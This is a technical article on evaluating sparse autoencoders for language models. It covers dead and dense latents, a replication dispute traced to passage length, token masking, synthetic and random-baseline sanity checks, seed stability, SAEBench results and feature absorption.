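Chaudhry and colleagues also log the recovery rate, which is the fraction of latents silent in one window that fire in the next. The rate is zero for permanently dead latents and 63% for latents that fire on average once per window, so a high rate suggests that the window is too short or that latents keep dying and reviving. They log the fraction of latents silent in a single batch as well, but warn that it is noisy because it includes latents that fire rarely.

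Their measures of inequality describe how evenly firings are spread across the live latents. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all latents fire equally often and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all firings. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of 128, the TopK SAE had a Gini coefficient of 0.90, though only 12% of its latents were dead. The most active tenth of its 4,096 latents accounted for 86% of firings, so those latents each fired on about 27% of tokens on average, compared with about 0.5% for the rest. A more even distribution isn't necessarily better, since real features differ greatly in how common they are.

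### Are dense latents artefacts?

Latents that fire on a large share of tokens are called dense, though there is no agreed cut-off. They all count as alive in the dead fraction. Researchers disagree about whether dense latents represent something in the language model or result from the way the SAE trains.

Some evidence suggests that dense latents are artefacts of training. Anthropic tried replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty, which levels off for large activations and so causes less shrinkage. The new SAEs recovered more loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced the problem to many more dense latents, some firing on over 10% of tokens, and could not fix it by adjusting the penalty. Since changing the penalty produced far more dense latents for the same language model, the training method must be responsible for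 at least some of them.

According to Gao and colleagues, dense latents can also arise when *k* is close to the number of dimensions, because an SAE can then reconstruct well by learning the directions with the most variance and using them on most tokens. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, many dense latents appeared from about *k* = 256, and especially at *k* = 512. At 512, removing a latent also affected the model's output less selectively, and the latents seemed noticeably less interpretable.

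But some dense latents have a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found the same top two in each. One is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more strongly later in a passage. The other is active on about 35% and fires more strongly near the beginning, excluding the first token. Every token has a position, and a model can use position in many ways, so a latent that tracks it should be dense.

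Position predicts how strongly the latents fire, which strengthens the evidence from recurrence. Recurrence alone would be inconclusive, because directions with high variance could also recur in every SAE.

The third-densest latent seems interpretable only when it activates strongly. It fires on about 30% of tokens, and its large activations, most often between 14.6 and 14.8, always occur on the first token of a passage. Passages in these experiments were 64 tokens long, so first tokens make up only 1.6% of the text. The other firings, about 95% of the total, are much weaker, and Gao and colleagues suspect they are interference from other directions that overlap with the first-token direction.

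## Which tokens are counted

Training code computes all four metrics over a sample of tokens, so the choice of tokens is part of each metric's definition. Two people can evaluate the same SAE with equivalent formulas and still get very different scores, as happened in 2024 when Samuel Marks re-evaluated Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs.

### A spliced loss that didn't replicate

Marks picked layers 1 and 7 more or less at random. The table shows the results next to those Bloom published in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*.

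| | Layer 1, Bloom | Layer 1, Marks | Layer 7, Bloom | Layer 7, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 57.3 | 65.4 |
| L1 | 41 | 44 | 138 | 137 |
| Explained variance | 98.4% | 92% | 93.1% | 82% |
| Live latents | 83% | 54% | 100% | 95% |
| Loss after splicing (nats) | 3.33 | 5.95 | 3.45 | 4.29 |

Bloom's and Marks's values for L0 and L1 roughly agreed. Marks thought the gap in explained variance was probably benign and attributed the lower count of live latents to a sample of only 8,192 tokens. The gap in loss was more alarming. The unmodified model has a loss of about 3.3 nats, so splicing in the layer 1 SAE added 0.03 nats by Bloom's measurement and 2.65 by Marks's. The larger increase cuts the typical probability of the right token from 3.7% to 0.26%. Marks thought the two of them were equally likely to have a bug.

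Marks first suspected that Bloom's loss was low because it counted padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a common length. Padding is easy to predict, so counting it could have made the loss look far too good, but Bloom's data seem to have contained little of it. Bloom first suspected noise, because the published losses might have come from one small batch at the end of training, but they were just as low when averaged over more batches.

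Bloom then wondered whether Marks had read activations from the wrong place. The SAE labelled layer 1 takes the residual stream after the first transformer block, so an off-by-one error is easy to make. Marks had already checked that two different libraries returned the same activations, and the agreement on L0 also made this explanation less likely.

The dataset was another possible cause, since Bloom had trained on OpenWebText. When Marks switched to it, mean squared error fell from 0.11 to 0.069 at layer 1 and from 1.1 to 0.81 at layer 7, but the loss after splicing rose to 6.45 and 4.38 nats. Bloom had generated text with an SAE spliced in and found the text about as good as usual, which seemed to rule out losses that high.

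Bloom also loaded one of Marks's SAEs and got poor results until adding the decoder bias to its input, which suggested that the two codebases handled the bias differently. Marks replied that both codebases subtract the bias before encoding, and Bloom withdrew the idea after finding that adding the bias helped only some of Marks's SAEs.

Logan Riggs traced the discrepancy to passage length. Bloom had trained and scored the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had measured the loss on passages of any length. The SAEs worked well within the first 128 positions and failed beyond them. After limiting the passages to 128 tokens, Marks replicated Bloom's results.

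Marks had also proposed splicing the original activations back in as a sanity check, to confirm that the loss stays at its normal value. This check is worth running because it catches errors in the splicing code, but it would not have found this problem, since both codebases could have passed it.

### Position in the passage

Marks's own SAEs for Pythia-70m did not fail on long passages, although Marks had also trained them on at most 128 tokens. Marks suggested two reasons, the first being how the models represent position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions to the residual stream, and training on 128-token passages exposes an SAE to only 128 of these vectors. Pythia adds no such vector because it uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention calculation. The other possible reason is that Marks had trained on passages of varying length, with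 the shorter ones padded on the left.

The exchange didn't test either explanation. Unfamiliar position vectors are a natural explanation at layer 0, where the residual stream consists only of token and position embeddings. This explanation is less convincing in later layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is a small part of them. But the damage at late positions is worst in the early layers, and the SAE for the last layer works well until about position 200.

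L0 and squared error also rise sharply beyond position 128. Marks's L0 should have been much higher than Bloom's if it was computed on the same long passages as the loss. Marks's code may have computed L0 on shorter passages, which would explain why only the loss differed so much.

When an SAE adds much more loss at later positions, the average over positions depends heavily on passage length. For example, if an SAE adds 0.03 nats at each of the first 128 positions and 3 nats at each later one, its average added loss is 0.03 nats on 128-token passages, 1.5 on 256-token passages and 2.6 on 1,024-token passages.

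Marks was torn about which number to report. The SAEs did well on the task Bloom had trained them for, and the metrics should reflect that, but anyone who applied them to ordinary text in GPT-2 would soon have problems. Marks suggested reporting the added loss both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths, and Bloom planned to train on longer passages and track the effect. A plot of added loss against position would be more informative than either average, and it takes almost no extra compute because the code already calculates a loss for every token.

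People who use published SAEs should first check the context length used in training. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 128 tokens for Bloom's SAEs. According to the SAELens guide, longer contexts produce better SAEs but slow down training. The guide's sample run uses 256 tokens, and the ready-made datasets it lists have context lengths from 128 to 8,192.

### Padding and packed documents

Padding lowers the reported loss, but its effect on loss recovered depends on how well the ablated model predicts padding. For example, suppose a model has an original loss of 3.3 nats, a spliced loss of 3.5 and a zero-ablation loss of 12. If 20% of the counted tokens are padding, which the model predicts perfectly with or without the SAE, the loss added by the SAE falls from 0.20 to 0.16 nats. If the ablated model also predicts padding perfectly, loss recovered stays at 97.7%, because all three losses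 shrink by the same proportion. If the ablated model's loss on padding is also 12 nats, loss recovered rises to 98.3%.

Padding also changes L0 and the count of dead latents. An SAE that uses 60 latents on each real token and 5 on each padding token would have an average L0 of 49 in this sample. Padding tokens also count towards the window for detecting dead latents, although most latents have no chance to fire on them. A window of ten million tokens then contains only eight million tokens of text, so a latent that fires on average once per ten million real tokens is labelled dead 45% of the time instead of 37%.

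Many training pipelines avoid padding by packing documents, which means joining them end to end and cutting the result into passages of equal length. The 2024 source code of SAELens does this. A document that doesn't fit in the space left in a passage continues in the next one, which starts with a beginning-of-sequence marker if that setting is on. A document that starts partway through a passage follows unrelated text, so its first words are hard to predict and the earlier text may influence the model. The original and spliced losses should therefore come from passages packed in the same way.

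### Masking special tokens

A beginning-of-sequence marker is only one token out of 128 in a short passage or 1,024 in a long one, so counting it barely changes L0. If an SAE uses 60 latents on each ordinary token and one on the marker, the average over 128 tokens is 59.5. Counting the marker affects explained variance far more, because in many models the first position accounts for most of the variance.

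Code can exclude special tokens by position or by token ID. Dropping only the first position leaves in any markers in the middle of a passage. SAELens' example for preparing GPT-2 data, for instance, puts a marker at the start of each 128-token passage and another between documents. Filtering by token ID removes both. In GPT-2, both markers are the same token, which many people also use for padding, so the filter can't treat the three uses differently.

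The loss depends on both which positions have their activations replaced and which positions are included in the average. If an SAE reconstructs the beginning-of-sequence vector badly, leaving that position out of the average hides very little of the damage, because later tokens attend to it and their predictions get worse. The code must keep the original activation at that position to prevent the reconstruction error there from affecting the loss.

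The loss can be misleading when training and evaluation use different masks. An SAE that never saw the marker in training may reconstruct it very badly, so splicing in the SAE at every position gives a higher loss than skipping the marker. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAE trained without the longest vectors had this kind of mismatch. If the SAE trained on markers but the evaluation skips them, the loss is lower than it would be with the SAE spliced in everywhere.

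The 2024 SAELens code put every position of every passage into the training buffer, including markers, so metrics computed on those batches included them. The markers also affected the scale of the activations under a setting that divides activations by their average norm, because a few very large vectors raise that average. If each passage has one marker with a norm of 3,000 and its other tokens have a norm of 100, the average is 123 with 128-token passages but 103 with 1,024-token passages. Scaling activations down shrinks squared error more than the L1 penalty, so the same coefficient weighs sparsity about 19% more heavily in the run with short passages.

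SAELens later added an option to train on a chosen range of token positions, which can exclude the first position. The range is saved in the SAE's configuration, so evaluation code can apply it too. The configuration files stored with published SAEs show how the developers selected training tokens, but an evaluator still has to check that L0, explained variance and the splicing code all use the same selection.

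### Which text to evaluate on

Scoring an SAE on its training text barely inflates the scores if the SAE sees each activation only once during training. Bloom drew new passages for each evaluation and wasn't worried about overfitting. Each SAE had about 38 million weights and trained on 300 million vectors of 768 numbers each, so it could memorise very little.

The kind of text matters more. At layer 1, Marks measured a squared error 37% lower on the dataset Bloom had trained on than on the first dataset Marks tried. An SAE's score on the kind of text it was trained on can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform on other text, even if none of the evaluation passages appeared in training.

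Chat models are a common case, since their conversations contain turn markers and a structure that web pages lack. *Breaking the Block* introduces FAST, a training method that uses data like that which a chat model normally receives and keeps it continuous instead of cutting it into blocks. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (2025), reports an error of 0.6468 for FAST on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 5.1985 and 1.5096 for two baselines.

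The direction of this result is clear, but its size depends on what the numbers represent. The earlier version describes them as mean squared errors, which would make FAST's error an eighth of the worse baseline's. The later version describes them as log-scaled, which would make it about one ninety-fifth if the logarithms are natural. FAST also changes both the kind of text and the way the code divides it, so the overall gap doesn't show how much either change matters. The later version reports that splicing in FAST's SAEs changed the loss by between −0.51% and 0.37%.

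### How many tokens are enough

Small evaluation samples can leave the loss very uncertain. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports an interval of 62% to 95% for the loss increase from the Pythia-410M SAE with 8 active latents. That estimate used 200 held-out passages of 256 tokens each, or about 51,000 tokens in total.

The interval is so wide partly because tokens from one passage are not independent. If the SAE fails on a passage's topic or format, many of its tokens suffer together. For *N* tokens in passages of length ℓ, the standard error of the average added loss is

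$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{1+(\ell-1)\rho}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between tokens and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same passage. With σ = 1 nat and 51,200 independent tokens, the standard error is 0.004 nats. A correlation of just 0.05 within 256-token passages raises it to 0.016.

Ohagwu accounted for this by resampling whole passages 5,000 times. Resampling individual tokens would probably have made the interval much too narrow. Narrowing the actual interval to two percentage points on either side would take about 70 times as much text, or 3.5 million tokens. For a fixed number of tokens, many short passages give a more precise average than a few long ones, but only long passages can reveal a failure like the one in Bloom's SAEs.

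Comparing two SAEs for the same model requires less text if both are evaluated on the same passages. Some passages are hard for both SAEs, and this shared variation cancels when you subtract one SAE's result from the other's on each passage and resample the differences. Using the same settings for both SAEs helps for the same reason. SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* supplies a default configuration file for each of its evaluations and recommends the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because some results vary slightly with batch size.

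## Known features and random baselines as tests

Researchers often take good reconstruction as evidence that an SAE has found the language model's features. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Activations are sparse sums of features, each with its own direction.
2. If only a few latents may fire on each token, no other set of directions reconstructs the activations well.
3. An SAE that reconstructs them well at a low L0 has therefore found the features.

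The argument fails if another set of directions works about as well as the true one. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, such a set existed only when L0 was too low. Later experiments set L0 correctly or replace learned directions with random ones.

### Known features at the correct L0

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated synthetic activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was exactly the weighted sum of the features present, which numbered 20 on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the average number present. The researchers measured recovery by comparing each feature with the most similar decoder direction.

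The data has two versions. In one, all features are equally common. In the other, the most common features appear in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies | Explained variance, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | about 71% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | about 71% |

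When all features occurred equally often, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. When feature frequencies varied, TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the other SAEs at the same explained variance. A researcher who saw only L0 and explained variance could not have told which SAE was better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

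The 7% to 9% figure overstates the failure because it counts every feature equally, whereas explained variance gives common features more weight. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, and the most common 9% produce about 59% of all firings. Correctly learned features could therefore account for much of the 71% explained variance. This explanation doesn't apply to the equal-frequency data, where BatchTopK found three features.

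Neither version contains noise, so an SAE with the true directions and the right activations would explain 100% of the variance. The experiment shows that wrong directions can explain about two thirds of it, but near-perfect scores might still require the true directions. However, SAEs for language models seldom come close to 100% unless a few directions dominate the variance.

The data are also very crowded. Suppose every present feature has a strength of 1 and the encoder already uses the true directions. In 100 dimensions, the 20 present features overlap so much with the rest that about 40 absent features produce an encoder output above 1, the typical output for a present feature. A single linear step therefore can't reliably pick out the right 20. SAEs may do better on a language model's activations if those are less crowded.

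### A larger synthetic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on features whose directions overlap less and that have more of the structure researchers expect in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, compared with roughly 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form trees. A child feature can be present only if its parent is, and siblings exclude one another, as "dog" and "bird" do under "animal". The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

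The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity, and averages over the *M* pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|d_j \cdot g_i\right|$$

Here *d*ⱼ is the decoder direction of latent *j* and *g*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, both of length one. The other measure, F1, tests whether each latent fires when its best-matching feature is present. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings where the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's appearances where the latent fires).

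Different SAEs did best on reconstruction and feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. Explained variance was highest for matching pursuit SAEs, which recovered features poorly. These SAEs choose their active latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best fits the remaining error and subtracting its contribution.

Reducing the number of dimensions makes the features overlap more. Other SAEs then explained less variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their MCC and F1 fell, showing worse recovery of the features. Their flexible selection apparently lets them fit the data by using chance overlaps between features.

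Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on the same benchmark and found a different order. At an L0 of 20, TopK led on both explained variance (89.7%) and average similarity to the true features (0.644), while Matryoshka came last on both (77.3% and 0.309). Explained variance ranks these four SAEs in the same order as similarity to the true features. The two papers' results don't directly contradict each other, because the training settings differed and Korznikov and colleagues used a similarity measure that lets several features share one latent. But the choice of measure and settings may decide which design appears to recover features best.

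The activations contain enough information to detect features more accurately than SAEs do. On *SynthSAEBench*, linear classifiers trained on labelled examples averaged an F1 of 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on smaller synthetic problems. It uses classical dictionary learning, which alternates between searching for the best sparse code and updating the directions. Starting from a TopK SAE's decoder, this method raised a recovery score on unfamiliar data from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. From a random start, it took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

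SAEs can also close the gap on the benchmark. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working largely on its own, raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes was an encoder that corrects its initial estimate. Making more than three corrections raised explained variance further but made the latents track the features less well. The gains did not clearly carry over to language models, where the new encoder failed at the setting that had worked on the benchmark and any benefit from gentler settings was too small to distinguish from noise.

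*SynthSAEBench* presents its data as a minimum test, arguing that an SAE that fails when features really are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. That doesn't quite follow, since real activations could be easier in other ways, such as by having more dimensions. The benchmark's settings are partly guesses, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate. Its data also treats every feature as a single direction, which may not be true of some concepts in a language model.

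### SAEs with frozen random parts

On real activations nobody can count recovered features, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE needs learned directions to score well. They trained three handicapped versions of each SAE:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value, and training adjusts the encoder.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting value stays at or above 0.8. After each step, the code pulls back any direction that has moved further.
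- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder directions random, which largely determines the contexts in which each latent can fire. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on 500 million tokens. The probing score is the accuracy of sparse probing with a single latent, where chance is 0.5. The causal editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without altering others.

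| SAE | Explained variance, Gemma-2-2B | Explained variance, Llama-3-8B | Probing, Gemma | Causal editing, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 80.5% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 69.9% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 42.6% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 42.4% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary compares trained SAEs with the best baseline on each test. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 on probing, against 0.69 for the frozen decoder, and 0.72 on causal editing, against 0.73 for the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. TopK had done very well on the synthetic data, but on Gemma it was no harder for the baselines to match than the other designs.

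Explained variance separates trained SAEs from the baselines more reliably than the downstream tests do. It was significantly higher for the trained SAE in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, while probing scores were significantly higher in 21 and causal editing scores in 20. On Gemma, the soft-frozen SAE left 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one, and the frozen decoder left almost three times as much. But a researcher who saw only the soft-frozen SAE's score of 78.5% couldn't tell that its directions had to stay close to random ones.

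The downstream scores may look alike partly because the tests are imprecise. Chanin ran single-latent probing five times on one Gemma SAE and estimated that two single-run scores must be about 0.035 apart to be reliably different. The trained SAE scored 0.029 higher than the frozen decoder, averaged over three seeds.

The frozen decoder in the table also reflected some information from the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance on Gemma fell from 57.0% to 43.0%.

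Even with fixed directions, an SAE can choose which of its 73,728 latents to use on each token and how strongly. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a frozen decoder to separate the benefit of this choice from the benefit of learning the directions, on vectors that summarise satellite observations for each pixel of a map. With 16 active latents out of 1,024, the random baseline explained 78% of the variance in one dataset, more than the first 16 principal components (70%). In another dataset it explained only 54%, while trained SAEs explained about 92%. A trained SAE that explained 78% of the variance would therefore be no better than the random baseline on the first dataset but well above it on the second. Measuring this baseline requires training another SAE, with a frozen decoder, on the same activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, each training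 run took about 12 hours on one GPU.

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. Korznikov and colleagues now criticize the metrics, and state that their findings are not a verdict against SAEs. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because when a baseline matches a trained SAE on a test, the SAE's score doesn't show that it learned the right features, but it may still have learned them.

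### How much a nearly frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder has the best reconstruction of the three baselines, but it is also the least random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. If *r* is the starting direction and *u* is any direction perpendicular to it, training can reach

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Each latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with whichever feature it learns.

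Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out exact matches but not partial ones, and latents can combine partial matches. One latent with a similarity of 0.6 explains at most 36% of a feature's squared length. If *p* latents share the same *u* but have unrelated starting directions, their sum explains

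$$\frac{0.36\,p}{0.36\,p + 0.64}$$

which is 69% for four latents and 77% for six. With 160 latents active per token, an SAE has room for such groups.

Stricter limits lowered explained variance, as this account predicts. With a limit of 0.95, each latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31, and explained variance on Gemma fell from 78.5% to 69.1%. A fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random start reached only 43.0%, so even small movements evidently increase explained variance a great deal.

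The soft-frozen result is therefore weak evidence that random directions reconstruct well, but better evidence that an SAE can reconstruct well without any single latent pointing along a feature. People who label or steer individual latents rely on those latents pointing along features. SAEs trained without soft-freezing may work similarly early in training. In one JumpReLU run, explained variance reached 80% after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to their starting values, and ended at 86%.

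Korznikov and colleagues also let the probing classifier use five latents, to test whether the trained SAE had a larger advantage with groups of latents. On Gemma, its lead over the best baseline grew from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five. They consider this gap too small to show a meaningful decomposition, though it suggests that training helps groups of latents more than single ones.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

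Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and random models. It was often far lower for a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, so the SAEs needed some structure in the activations to reconstruct them well. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

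Random weights may preserve sparse structure already in the text. Suppose an input is a sparse sum *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are directions and *z* lists how much of each is present. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, a sparse sum with the same *z* and new directions. An SAE could recover those directions correctly, and so reach high explained variance on a random model, without revealing anything the model had learned. Explained variance therefore can't distinguish what a model computes from what its input already contains.

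The latents differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activations spread over different tokens. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that this explains why automated explanations scored similarly for trained and random models, since a latent that fires on one word is the easiest kind to explain. They also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had tried random weights in 2023. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token latents and others they couldn't interpret, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does. Heap and colleagues don't dispute this, and claim only that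 good aggregate scores do not establish it for a given SAE.

### Different seeds, different latents

If only one set of directions reconstructed activations well, SAEs trained with different random seeds should find that set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

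By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia SAE appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear, accurate explanations, so a single run probably misses some interpretable latents.

However, the random seed hardly affects reconstruction. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with three different seeds, its explained variance had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. If reconstruction varied as little across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, then many different sets of latents can reconstruct activations about equally well.

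Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar split when they varied the amount of training data. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens recovered nearly as much loss as a reference SAE trained on 500 million. But only 29% of their latents closely matched the reference's, and with 5 million tokens only 2% did. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under several conditions, such SAEs converge on the same latents as the data grows. One of these conditions, that all the best solutions share the same directions, is close to an assumption behind the argument from reconstruction.

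*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a more favourable account of seed differences. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs, requiring a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 for a match. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents mattered little to reconstruction. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less harm to explained variance and next-token loss.

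The unstable latents also occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example to show how this can happen. It has 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 that lie in one plane. SAEs with different seeds reliably found the 80, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can span the same plane, so good reconstruction does not determine which 20 generated the data.

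Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent, and Delisle and Tan traced some instability to a single dominant direction. Finding a stable subspace doesn't justify labeling one unstable latent within it, because another training run would have divided the subspace differently.

Better reconstruction can come with less reproducible latents. At an L0 of about 60, Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAE explained 83.3% of the variance and 81% of its latents were stable, while TopK explained 89.2% with only 52% stable. The trade-off isn't strict, since JumpReLU explained 88.4%, nearly as much as TopK, with 62% stable.

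Reproducibility also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one, for which the stable fraction of latents fell sharply. Retraining with a few seeds is therefore a useful check on individual latents, but it can't prove that a latent is correct. Every run has the same objective and may produce the same error, such as mixing features when L0 is too low.

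## Do better scores predict more interpretable latents?

The SAE design with the best reconstruction at a given L0 is often not the one that does best on tests of its latents. The main evidence comes from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. The SAEs have three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in scores.

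### What the tests measure

Besides loss recovered, SAEBench has seven evaluations that look at the latents:

- Automated interpretability scoring asks a judge model to predict, from another model's description of a latent, which of 14 new passages activate it. Ten of the 14 are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time.
- Sparse probing covers 35 labelled concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. For each one, the code picks the latent that best separates positive from negative examples and trains a classifier on that latent alone. It also tries two and five latents.
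- The absorption test checks whether a latent for a word's first letter leaves part of its job to other latents.
- RAVEL copies latent values from one name to another, for instance from Tokyo to Paris, to see whether this changes only the intended fact.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The code sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then recognises professions in balanced data.
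- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets the latents for one class to zero and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- The unlearning test suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and checks whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.

The last four test disentanglement, which means that separate concepts have separate latents.

### Where the rankings disagree

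At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and then Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents form nested groups. But in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, the widest Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They often lost this lead above 200. They also had no advantage on SCR with Pythia-160M, perhaps because a small model represents professions and gender less clearly.

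Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing SAEs, whose penalty gradually becomes more like a count of active latents. But the p-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption.

Width also had mixed effects. As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability scores generally rose for every design. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most of the others. Some of this decline may come from too little training, since Karvonen and colleagues trained wide SAEs on no more tokens than narrow ones.

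Lower L0 values often improved automated interpretability scores, while higher values improved reconstruction, raised RAVEL and TPP scores, and reduced absorption. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at L0 values above 400, well outside the range most researchers use. Sparse probing and SCR scores were sometimes highest at intermediate values.

### How one latent absorbs another's role

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. The latent fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

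The model can still output the first letter of "short" because the word latent supplies that information. Setting the word latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the word latent's direction that points along "starts with S". This part is easy to overlook because the word latent is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the letter latent is. But the word latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

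A simplified version shows why training produces this. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *w* the direction for the word "short", both of length one and orthogonal. An SAE can represent the two features in either of these ways:

| Token | Activation | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | *s* | letter latent fires | letter latent fires |
| "short" | *s* + *w* | letter and word latents fire | word latent fires |

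With separate latents, the word latent adds *w* to the reconstruction. With absorption, it adds *s* + *w*, and the letter latent does not activate on "short". Both solutions reconstruct both tokens perfectly, so explained variance and loss recovered are the same. Neither has a dead latent. Of the four training metrics, only L0 differs, and it is lower with absorption.

Suppose 2% of tokens are words that start with S and have their own latents, and another 3% are other words that start with S. The letter and word latents together add 0.07 to L0 if the letter latent fires on all of these words, but only 0.05 if absorption stops it from firing on the words with their own latents. An SAE can lower L0 in the same way wherever a general feature has specific cases.

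Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption also lowers an L1 penalty at every step along the way. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. On "short", the letter latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the word latent, which now adds *w* + δ*s*, has an activation of 1. The average L1 penalty from the two latents is

$$p_{\text{both}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{letter only}}$$

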